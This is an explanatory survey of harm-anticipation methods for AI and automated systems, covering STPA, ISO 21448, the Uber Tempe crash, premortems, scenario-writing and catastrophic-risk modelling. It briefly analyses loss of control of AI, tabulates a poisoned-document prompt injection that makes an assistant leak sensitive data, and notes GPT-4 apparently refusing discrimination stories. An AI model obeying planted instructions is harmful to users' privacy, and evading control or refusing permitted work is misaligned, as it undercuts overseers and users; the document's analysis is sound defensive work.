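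The main addition was to the loss scenarios. Some losses in the cases began when an update, retraining or wider use changed a system's behaviour faster than people adjusted the safeguards. Analysts don't usually look for this because they traditionally apply STPA to systems with fixed capabilities.

The heating system could go wrong in the same way. An update might shorten the wait from three hours to one, and a tenant who naps after lunch would wake in a cold flat. Or the landlord might install the system in a home for people with dementia, who tell it they are going out and forget to tell it they are back. The rule about 16°C would no longer protect them. The control diagram shows the landlord which commands to recheck, but somebody has to recheck them after every such change.

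### Loss of control

If accidents come from inadequate control, STPA is an obvious candidate for studying how people could lose control of an AI system altogether. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) examined how the characteristics of AI could undermine each part of a simple control loop. They considered how the controller makes decisions, its process model, the process it controls, the sensors and actuators in between, and delays. From this they developed prompts for people who run systems containing AI, which they demonstrated on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

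The prompts cover a system already in operation with a single control loop. Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully dealt with groups of agents, systems that change their own training, or arrangements in which nobody is clearly in control. They also don't address how to give an AI system the right goals or whether a company should build it at all. They say it is an open question whether the framework would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and that there can be no evidence yet. One reason for doubt is that analysts need some idea of a controller's process model, but developers often can't explain why a large model does what it does.

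### Two safety standards for cars

The car industry has separate standards for harm caused by faults and harm that occurs without them. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including its software. Engineers who apply it assume that the car would be safe if these systems worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the danger that remains without such faults. ISO considers this particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

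ISO 21448 depends on three terms, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, illustrate with driving examples:

- An **insufficiency of specification** is a gap or mistake in what the engineers asked for. They might have chosen a detection range that is too short for the roads the car will use.
- A **performance insufficiency** is a technical limitation, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles.
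- A **triggering condition** is a set of circumstances that activates one of these weaknesses. Bad weather or an obstacle with an unusual appearance can do so.

In the heating system, the rule that no movement means nobody is there is an insufficiency of specification, and a tenant ill in bed is the triggering condition. Harm also depends on the rest of the situation. A car that fails to brake hurts nobody on an empty road, and even if a vehicle is stopped ahead, its driver may pull away in time.

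The ISO standard includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. It excludes cyberattacks, which have their own standard, and deliberate abuse.

Engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers them as follows. The examples are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
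|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: someone uses a marked crossing in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Area 2: low sun dazzles the camera, and the engineers know it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a combination nobody has considered, which the car handles well | Area 3: a combination nobody has considered, in which the car misses a person |

The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. Engineers can address a known hazard by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They search for unknown hazards through simulation and long test drives, and each one they find moves from Area 3 to Area 2.

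Engineers can estimate an upper limit on how often the car would meet a hazard they haven't found. If dangerous events occur independently at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after 300,000 kilometres without a dangerous event, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/300,000, or one per 100,000 kilometres. This figure applies only to the same software on a similar mix of roads, so a major update would make it less reliable.

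The standard gives engineers a process but leaves much of the method to them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima complain that it suggests analysing a system's design for insufficiencies without explaining concretely how. STPA is one way to do this analysis.

### The crash in Tempe

The pedestrian whom Uber's self-driving car killed in Arizona in March 2018 was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, at night and away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

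| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
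| 1.2 | Found a bicycle fully in its lane, with no room left to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was roughly 110 metres away when the radar first detected her. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, which would have stopped the car in about 20²/(2 × 7) = 29 metres.

No sensor or system reported a fault. The software was late because of its design. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. It also assigned no destination to pedestrians away from crosswalks. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to NTSB. However, NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving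 System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that the software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, and it expected the human operator to take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. By the end of the delay, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

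This delay fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of engineers who feared oversensitive braking. But the car also had Volvo's own emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

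Under ISO 21448, leaving out jaywalkers and discarding the tracking record were specification insufficiencies. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk was the triggering condition. The case belongs in Area 2 rather than Area 3 because people commonly cross roads this way and the NTSB describes the risk from the software's limitations as "anticipated".

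An FMEA limited to sensor and brake failures would probably have missed all this. With STPA, analysts would have had to ask when a late braking command is unsafe and who is in control during the one-second delay. In this crash it was the operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about automation complacency. However, fitting a method to a crash afterwards is easier than using it in advance, and the full version of ISO 21448 was not published until 2022.

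### SMIRK, a safety case for one country road

Restricting the environment in which a system operates can reduce the number of unknown hazards. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency-braking system for a simulated car and published a complete safety case for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use.

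SMIRK's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, is narrow. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The pedestrian can cross at any angle, so the specification includes jaywalking, but not someone sitting or lying on the road.

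The team identified two hazards: SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake when nobody was there, which they call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. Making a detector more sensitive reduces the risk of missing a pedestrian but tends to increase ghost braking, which is the dilemma behind Uber's one-second delay. To limit ghost braking, SMIRK has an extra component that rejects images unlike its training data, and a set of common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians don't fly.

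The requirements allow SMIRK to miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images. In 99% of five-image sequences, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would miss two or more images in 1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 4.2% of sequences, about four times the 1% allowed. To meet that limit, it would have to miss only about 3% of images.

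Real misses also cluster, because whatever hides a person in one image is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that a car can make up for missing a person in one image by braking harder a moment later, but not for missing them in a long run of images. An average error rate doesn't show whether the misses were isolated or consecutive.

Even this small domain required 34 items of evidence. The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, using eight human figures at various speeds, angles and distances. Covering each scenario by day and night, on dry and wet roads, and with one or two pedestrians would have required 39,424. The woman in Tempe would have been outside SMIRK's domain because she was crossing a multi-lane road at night with a bicycle. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated images are a particularly limited source of non-pedestrian examples,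 and that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation of their method, STPA, analysts found all the causes that older methods had found and many others, while using much less time and far fewer resources. For some of these evaluations, they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops.

A controlled comparison supports the claim that STPA finds more, but not the claim about time. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used FMEA, fault trees and STPA to find safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective method and the slowest. The experiment was small, and experienced engineers might do better with an FMEA than students who had just learned it. Leveson and Thomas also credit STPA with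 avoiding expensive redesign later, which an experiment with students can't measure.

Rismani and colleagues reached a similar view when they compared FMEA with STPA on text-to-image models. They found that STPA gave more structure and accounted better for hazards arising from how a company organises its work. They then built their own guideline on STPA, so this is weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be.

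Adding more steps to the analysis can lengthen the list of hazards again. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension in which analysts also examine how developers build the model. The extension produced a longer list of hazards, but it was more complex and took more time. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since some of the extra hazards may never matter. A more informative test is to give analysts a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and see who finds the cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mentions a blind study of this kind on a high-pressure coolant system. Leveson and Thomas say that in some such cases only STPA revealed the cause. This is encouraging, but a handful of accidents can't establish how often that would happen.

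The extra work is easier to justify for an insulin pump than for an app that suggests recipes. Teams can also start small. Rismani and colleagues recommend a first diagram with three or four controllers and four or five commands.

### Different analysts, different hazards

The results of an STPA depend on who does it. If the landlord's analysts list only energy costs and damaged pipes as losses, they will never look for ways the tenant could be left cold. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a written list at least lets others notice what is missing. They also suggest that several different analysts work separately and compare results.

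Comparing reviewers' results also helps estimate how many problems they have all missed, as Borg and colleagues did when they reviewed SMIRK's requirements. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one analyst finds 12 hazards, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate is too low if both analysts tend to miss the same hazards, which is a good reason to include a tenant as well as two engineers.

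### Deciding without probabilities

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so the landlord can't use it to decide which of 16 hazards to fix first. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people don't fail at random the way metal parts do, and that calculated failure rates can be badly wrong. For example, a manufacturer of aircraft batteries calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

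This is a good argument against false precision, but the landlord still has a limited budget. Analysts can use STPA to find the paths to harm, then make rough estimates for those whose fixes would need money from that budget. Under ISO 21448, engineers combine the two approaches. They assess how severe a hazard is and whether people could control it, and they set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable.

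### General-purpose models

SMIRK's engineers could list the conditions in which it would work. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this, because users may ask it for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with the image tools. They found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, so they limited the analysis to making and publishing a particular storyboard, where an artist controls the prompts and decides what to release. A company that deploys a model for one purpose can limit its analysis in the same way, but the model's developer can't do this for every customer.

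An AI agent may receive an endless variety of requests, but it acts on other systems through a limited set of tools, such as those for sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file. The tools are a more manageable place to start, and analysts can treat each one as a command and check it for the four forms. A payment could go to the wrong person, go out before anyone has approved it, or never go out at all. An agent that can run any code it writes has too many possible actions for this method, unless the company restricts what the code can reach. A list of tools also doesn't cover a chatbot's words, which can cause harm through what the reader then decides to do.

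## How well scenario exercises find harms

Researchers have tested scenario exercises much as they have tested STPA, by giving people a plan or system and comparing what they find using different methods. Much of this research concerns the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. The team then shares these reasons and uses them to strengthen the plan.

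### The 30% figure

Klein wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007) that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. He credited this to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and many people have repeated the figure since.

The paper by Mitchell and her colleagues doesn't support the word "correctly" because, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, they counted reasons without assessing how good they were. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who treated it as possible. If a team lists 13 reasons instead of 10, the three extra ones could all be wrong.

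### Premortems against other methods

Collins describes a later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or served as a control group. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had overrated the plan, and confidence ratings can't show whether they had.

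Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) had a better standard of comparison because they used a project whose outcome they knew. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They also found more of the serious problems that the people running the real project had missed.

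This is the most informative premortem experiment, but it covers one project, and 101 people make at most 25 teams of that size. An experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) had a similar result. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) reports that they asked 111 auditors from a large accounting firm to look for possible fraud, and that the premortem beat brainstorming on the number and quality of risks identified.

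Imagining the worst case comes closer to matching a premortem than brainstorming does. When 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task, the premortem and worst-case methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, though of different kinds. When 82 people evaluated a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. So a team with enough time could reasonably do both.

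A premortem may not need a team. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students assess a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals lost similar amounts of confidence, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

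The exercise can also bias the reasons people give for failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) presents four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An AI team with the same bias might list hostile users and poor data from a supplier but leave out its own rushed testing.

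### Stories about AI

Premortem participants usually work on the project, so they may know little about the people it could hurt. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, describe a way to include those people. Participants learn what a technology can do and how it seems to be developing, then each write a story about its effects. The researchers then sort the harms in the stories. Kieslich and colleagues argue that experts miss harms outside their own experience, and that companies may focus on the risks that are least disruptive to address. They acknowledge that what participants learn beforehand can bias their stories.

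*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) built on earlier scenario exercises, which had produced a list of 50 types of harm from generative AI in news and other media. GPT-4 wrote three short stories about each type, set in the United States in 2029, and then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act were in force. Article 50 requires some providers and users of AI to disclose, for example, that content is artificial.

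Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm and kept 117 pairs covering 39 types. They then recruited 234 US residents, who each read three pairs and scored them without expert guidance. Six people rated each pair, and half of them read the rewritten story first.

| Question, scored from 1 to 5 | Average for the original story | Change with the EU rule |
|---|---|---|
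| How severe is the harm? | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| How plausible is the story? | 3.94 | −0.03 |
| How many people could it affect? | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| How specific is it to vulnerable people? | 3.06 | −0.13 |

The rule significantly lowered the severity of several harms, including those to workers and politics, but not of harms to education, security or social cohesion. "Media fatigue" scored slightly worse with the rule, perhaps because labels give people more to read, but the difference was too small to rely on.

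These scores measure reactions to stories in which GPT-4 decided how well the rule worked. In one story, a reader feels trapped in partisan news until a label prompts her to look for opposing views by human authors. Raters scored this version two points less severe than the original, but a real reader might ignore the label. The researchers didn't have GPT-4 rewrite the stories with an irrelevant law, so some of the improvement could come from the rewriting. Barnett and colleagues propose the method as a cheap first step before experiments or pilot programmes, and it is much better suited to that than to judging a law.

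### Harms that the model left out

The same study gives clearer evidence about what a language model misses. GPT-4 failed on 11 of the 50 types of harm even when the researchers asked for each by name. Asked for physical harm, it wrote about anxiety and paranoia. The other failures were:

- discrimination, damage to reputation and machine autonomy;
- freedom of expression, legal action and lack of regulation;
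- accountability, attribution, explainability and reframing in the news.

The researchers suspect that content moderation kept GPT-4 from writing stories about discrimination. Newer models may cover more of the listed harms, but a model that avoids unpleasant subjects will still be poor at finding some of them.

The stories covered a narrower range of harms when the researchers named only a broad theme. Of ten stories about well-being, nine involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. Asking for more stories is a slow way to widen the range. If a type of harm appears in 1% of stories, a team needs about 300 stories for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Giving the model a list of harm types is quicker, but someone has to write the list first.

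The people whose stories produced the list named harms that the model missed. The list also includes slow harms that rarely appear in incident records, such as addiction and over-reliance on AI. Showing that these people named harms experts had missed would require experts to make their own list for the same technology.

Researchers increasingly ask people without professional expertise to write scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers from the previous ten years that used scenarios to explore a technology's future. In 64% of them, non-experts helped to write the scenarios or judged them. But anticipating threats and risks was the main aim of only 10 papers, while learning what people need and value was the main aim of 22, so the method's popularity is weak evidence that it finds harms.

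### Tools that suggest harms

Some researchers have built tools that use language models to help developers think of harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) pairs each way an AI system could misbehave with each group of people it could affect. Online workers and a language model then complete a short story about each pair. This produced 4,113 examples of harm for five uses of AI. The workers and the model together gave more varied examples than either did alone.

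Nine responsible AI professionals examined the tool's results and found harms and affected people they thought they would have overlooked. They also noted that using the tool could mean reviewing harms instead of thinking them up. It produced about 820 examples per use, so a reviewer spending one minute on each would need nearly 14 hours.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) shows developers news about related incidents while they write instructions for a language model. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which they can edit. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. This result is more useful than a long list of harms because it suggests that they had learned something.

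*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by risk level under the AI Act. In tests on facial recognition, 25 practitioners found the uses realistic and judged about 95% of the risk levels correct. Many of the uses were new to them, and an unexpected use can bring an unexpected harm, as with the insurers in Microsoft's hospital example. A 2025 successor, *RiskRAG*, drafts a report on a model's risks from other developers' reports and recorded incidents, and developers preferred it to the usual documentation.

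These studies give some evidence that the tools' suggestions are relevant, but they don't measure what share of a product's eventual harms a tool would find. Reviewers can reject a bad suggestion, but they can't penalize a tool for missing a harm that none of them has thought of.

### Comparing warnings with incidents

One way to test warnings is to compare them with what later went wrong. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models on the website Hugging Face. They extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk and compared them with the risks researchers write about and with cases in the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and safety, while researchers paid more attention to effects on society. Both groups largely overlooked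 fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incidents.

This fits the high counts of malicious use in incident records. However, developers may have thought of a risk and not mentioned it. Someone who publishes a voice generator can easily guess that criminals will use it for scams, but has little reason to say so. The incident records probably also overrepresent deepfakes, as Li and colleagues suspect, so the comparison may exaggerate how badly developers neglect fraud. The comparison also can't reveal harms missing from both the warnings and the records.

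### Failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways to get the future wrong. In a failure of nerve, people can't imagine that something entirely new is possible. In a failure of imagination, their picture of the future is too simple to capture what will happen. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford think failures of imagination are now the more serious problem in AI, since people readily believe that AI can do almost anything (*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, 2020).

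Boyarskaya and colleagues examined 35 papers for the 2020 NeurIPS conference, which had asked researchers to discuss the possible harm from their work. Some researchers considered only mass disasters or harm to companies. Others thought that theoretical work was exempt. Some assumed that only users, never developers, have bad intentions, which resembles Gandhi's finding about premortems. A few researchers did better, including some who noted that their method could hurt people paid to label data by hand. Boyarskaya and colleagues don't count how many papers fell into each group, so their survey doesn't show how common these failures are.

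A longer checklist may not help, because it can restrict people's attention to the harms already on it. Boyarskaya and colleagues recommend asking who could be affected in a particular setting, including people who never use the system, and how much control they would have. They also want those people to take part. Even then, the system may later be used in a different setting. For example, software built to detect sentiment in product reviews was later used to predict suicidal intent.

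Exercises are also hard to time. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its social effects. By the time they understand the effects, change has become slow and expensive. Exercises are therefore worth repeating after the first users arrive, when there is more evidence of the effects and the design isn't yet fixed.

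### Vivid stories and recent news

A detailed story helps people notice a harm but misleads them about its probability. Adding a condition to an event cannot make it more likely, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the last term is at most 1. People often judge the more detailed event to be more likely, a mistake called the **conjunction fallacy**.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the suspension happens in every case where both events happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for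 the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

For the same reason, the high plausibility scores for GPT-4's stories aren't good evidence that the events are likely. Each rewritten story also required the United States to adopt a version of the European rule, yet the raters found it almost exactly as plausible as the original. They may have taken the law as given, so this isn't a clear case of the fallacy.

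A team can wrongly dismiss a harm because each story about it seems far-fetched. If a harm can come about in 20 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. It therefore makes sense to use detailed stories to find the ways a harm could happen, then estimate the probability that it happens by any route.

People also tend to think something is likely if examples come easily to mind, which favours whatever has been in the news. The threat papers in Barnett and colleagues' review followed the trends of their time: smart homes in 2019, privacy in 2020, virtual and augmented reality in 2022 and 2023, and AI in 2024. Researchers have good reasons to examine new technology first, but older technology continues to cause harm after it gets less attention.

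Exercises based on past cases can strengthen this tendency. CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* recommends searching the AI Incident Database for problems with similar products, and Farsight shows developers news stories. Both can help developers avoid repeating known mistakes, but they are less likely to reveal harms that nobody has reported. Participants can guard against this by writing down their own ideas before they see any examples.

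### From more ideas to fewer harms

Most of these studies measure how many ideas people have, how varied or convincing the ideas are, or how confident people feel. An idea reduces harm only if somebody acts on it and the action works. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people in ten teams that spent a year making video games. In premortems early in the year, the teams found an average of 17.8 reasons their project might fail and 16.7 remedies. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, but few teams simplified their designs.

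There is a little evidence that premortems improve results. Fifty-two army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, some with a premortem and some with the usual military way of checking a plan. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. These findings may not carry over to AI systems, because the harm from an AI system can take years to appear, while a foul in a field exercise is obvious within minutes.

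A similar trial for AI would have to be large. Suppose 10% of new systems cause a serious incident, and a scenario exercise would halve that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 430 systems whose developers did the exercise and 430 whose developers didn't. They would also have to follow the systems long enough for incidents to occur and look for unreported harm.

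A blind test, which some researchers have run with STPA, would be cheaper. It could use an AI system whose harms are already known, such as the Arkansas home care algorithm. Language models may have been trained on accounts of that case, so a fair test of them would require harms that became known only after their training data ends.

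## Scenarios of catastrophic risk and the legal duty to foresee harm

A blind test needs a harm that has already happened, so nobody can run one for a catastrophe such as a pandemic started with AI's help. The case for taking such a risk seriously therefore rests mainly on scenarios. European law also requires some companies to look for harms before they occur, including a few harms on this scale.

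### Reasoning without frequencies

A carmaker whose cars drive 300,000 kilometres without a dangerous event can put a useful upper limit on how often such events happen. The same calculation is almost useless for AI catastrophes. None has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release, which gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.75 a year. At a rate just under that, the chance of a catastrophe in any given year would be about 53%. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although models and their uses keep changing.

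Because the whole catastrophe has never happened, analysts divide it into steps and look for evidence about each one. Some of the steps may already have happened. For example, hackers have used an AI agent to break into real organisations, so a scenario that starts with such a break-in has a documented first step. The evidence is usually weakest for the later steps, where a limited harm has to grow into a disaster.

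*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs each of six possible AI catastrophes with a past event. It compares environmental damage to the thinning of the ozone layer by CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The appliances worked well, and the damage affected everyone. Scientists warned in 1974 that such chemicals might destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to phase them out. The comparison shows that a useful product can do global damage without breaking down, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to do the same.

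### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely different sequences of events are to damage a reactor's core. They can often rely on known failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) revised the method for general-purpose AI, which has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

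The assessors start with the system's aspects. Capabilities are what it can do, domain knowledge is what it knows about subjects such as biology or computer security, and affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act. Impact domains are what could be harmed, whether individuals, society or the natural world. For each aspect, the assessors imagine the highest level plausible for this system, keep everything else the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also examine combinations, since knowledge of computer security is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

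They then trace a pathway from a source to a harm, working forward from the system and backward from the damage. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that looks up answers in a store of documents:

| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The assistant can add outside documents to its store |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker can plant a document with false data or hidden instructions |
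| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation | It retrieves the document during an ordinary query and follows the instructions |
| Hazard close to the harm | It sends sensitive data to someone with no right to see it |
| Where the harm falls | People's privacy and security |

Pathways to societal harm are longer. In another of their examples, a diagnostic system is slightly biased against one group of patients. The small harms add up, other hospitals adopt similar systems, and doctors come to rely on them, until the group gets worse care throughout the health service.

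Finally, the assessors estimate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is within a set period. They use broad bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money, jobs and the environment. Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessors can use that as partial evidence for one step. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

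Estimating the probability of each step within a broad band still leaves the total risk very uncertain. Suppose a pathway that could kill 3.5 million people has three steps, and each has a 1% to 10% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of all three is then between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of deaths is between 3.5 and 3,500. The table gives this thousandfold range a risk level of 5 or 6, so anyone who saw only that score would greatly overestimate how much the assessors knew.

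The table avoids a fault in the UK government's scoring system, which can rank a rare catastrophe below a minor problem. The table gives a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths a score of 6, and a probable accident that kills one person a score of 4. But the published scales contain slips. In four of its bands, the severity table treats one death as equivalent to $10 million of damage. At that rate, the band for 40,000 deaths should start at $400 billion, but it starts at $40 billion. The likelihood scale also has no band for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

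The summary reports the highest risk level found for each group of aspects, so that minor scenarios can't dilute a serious one. But a team that writes more scenarios will tend to report a higher score for the same system, so comparisons between companies mean little unless the teams put in similar effort. The tool is a spreadsheet and still an early version. Expert reviewers liked its structure, but Wisakanto and colleagues don't report testing whether it finds more hazards than other methods or whether two teams reach the same scores.

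### Pathways without probabilities

Chin's method is simpler and doesn't estimate probabilities. For each catastrophe, it identifies the hazard, the event that releases the harm, and the consequence, then maps the steps between them and the places where someone could intervene. Chin calls this risk modelling rather than threat modelling because a threat implies an attacker, and some catastrophes can happen without one.

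The environmental pathway has no attacker and no malfunction:

1. Demand for AI grows, and companies build data centres that use a lot of energy (the hazard).
2. The data centres draw more power from carbon-intensive sources (the event).
3. Emissions rise and damage the environment (the consequence).

Developers could make training more efficient at the first step, and governments could expand clean energy at the second. The damage builds up continuously, so no single moment triggers it. The last step is the least certain. Chin cites an estimate that the 200 leading digital companies produce 0.8% of the world's energy-related emissions, so AI's share would have to grow a lot before it could cause a climate catastrophe largely by itself.

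Wisakanto and colleagues address harm without malfunction more directly. They require assessors to consider both **competence-based hazards**, in which a system succeeds at something people don't want, and **incompetence-based hazards**, in which it fails at something they do want. They expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms and to be harder to test for, because there is no standard list of unwanted successes.

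This distinction differs from the one between system failure and harm from correct operation. A model that skilfully pursues a goal its developers never intended is a competence-based hazard, but it has not met its specification. A model that helps a criminal is also a competence-based hazard, although the harm comes through misuse. Chin uses the same distinction as one of seven dimensions for describing a risk, but it is hard to apply. Chin leaves open in the text whether a gradual loss of control comes from competence or failure, but attributes it to competence in the summary table.

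Neither method has a separate category for context change, but assessors using the spreadsheet must write down their assumptions about the system's surroundings, which they can check later.

### Several harms at once

Both methods mostly follow one pathway at a time. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a catastrophe caused by several harms that make each other worse. The argument is that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make the total much greater than the sum of the parts, and that the total will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

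Bales lists harms including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, and lower wages or higher unemployment. Most don't require a malfunction. Accidents could get worse even as AI becomes more reliable than people, because one failure in a highly connected system can bring down the whole system.

Disasters that interact can cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. Suppose a disease outbreak alone would kill 10,000 people and a cyberattack on hospitals alone would kill 500. If the attack comes during the outbreak, and false rumours persuade people to refuse treatment, 30,000 might die. An assessor who estimated the deaths from each event separately and added them would expect 10,500.

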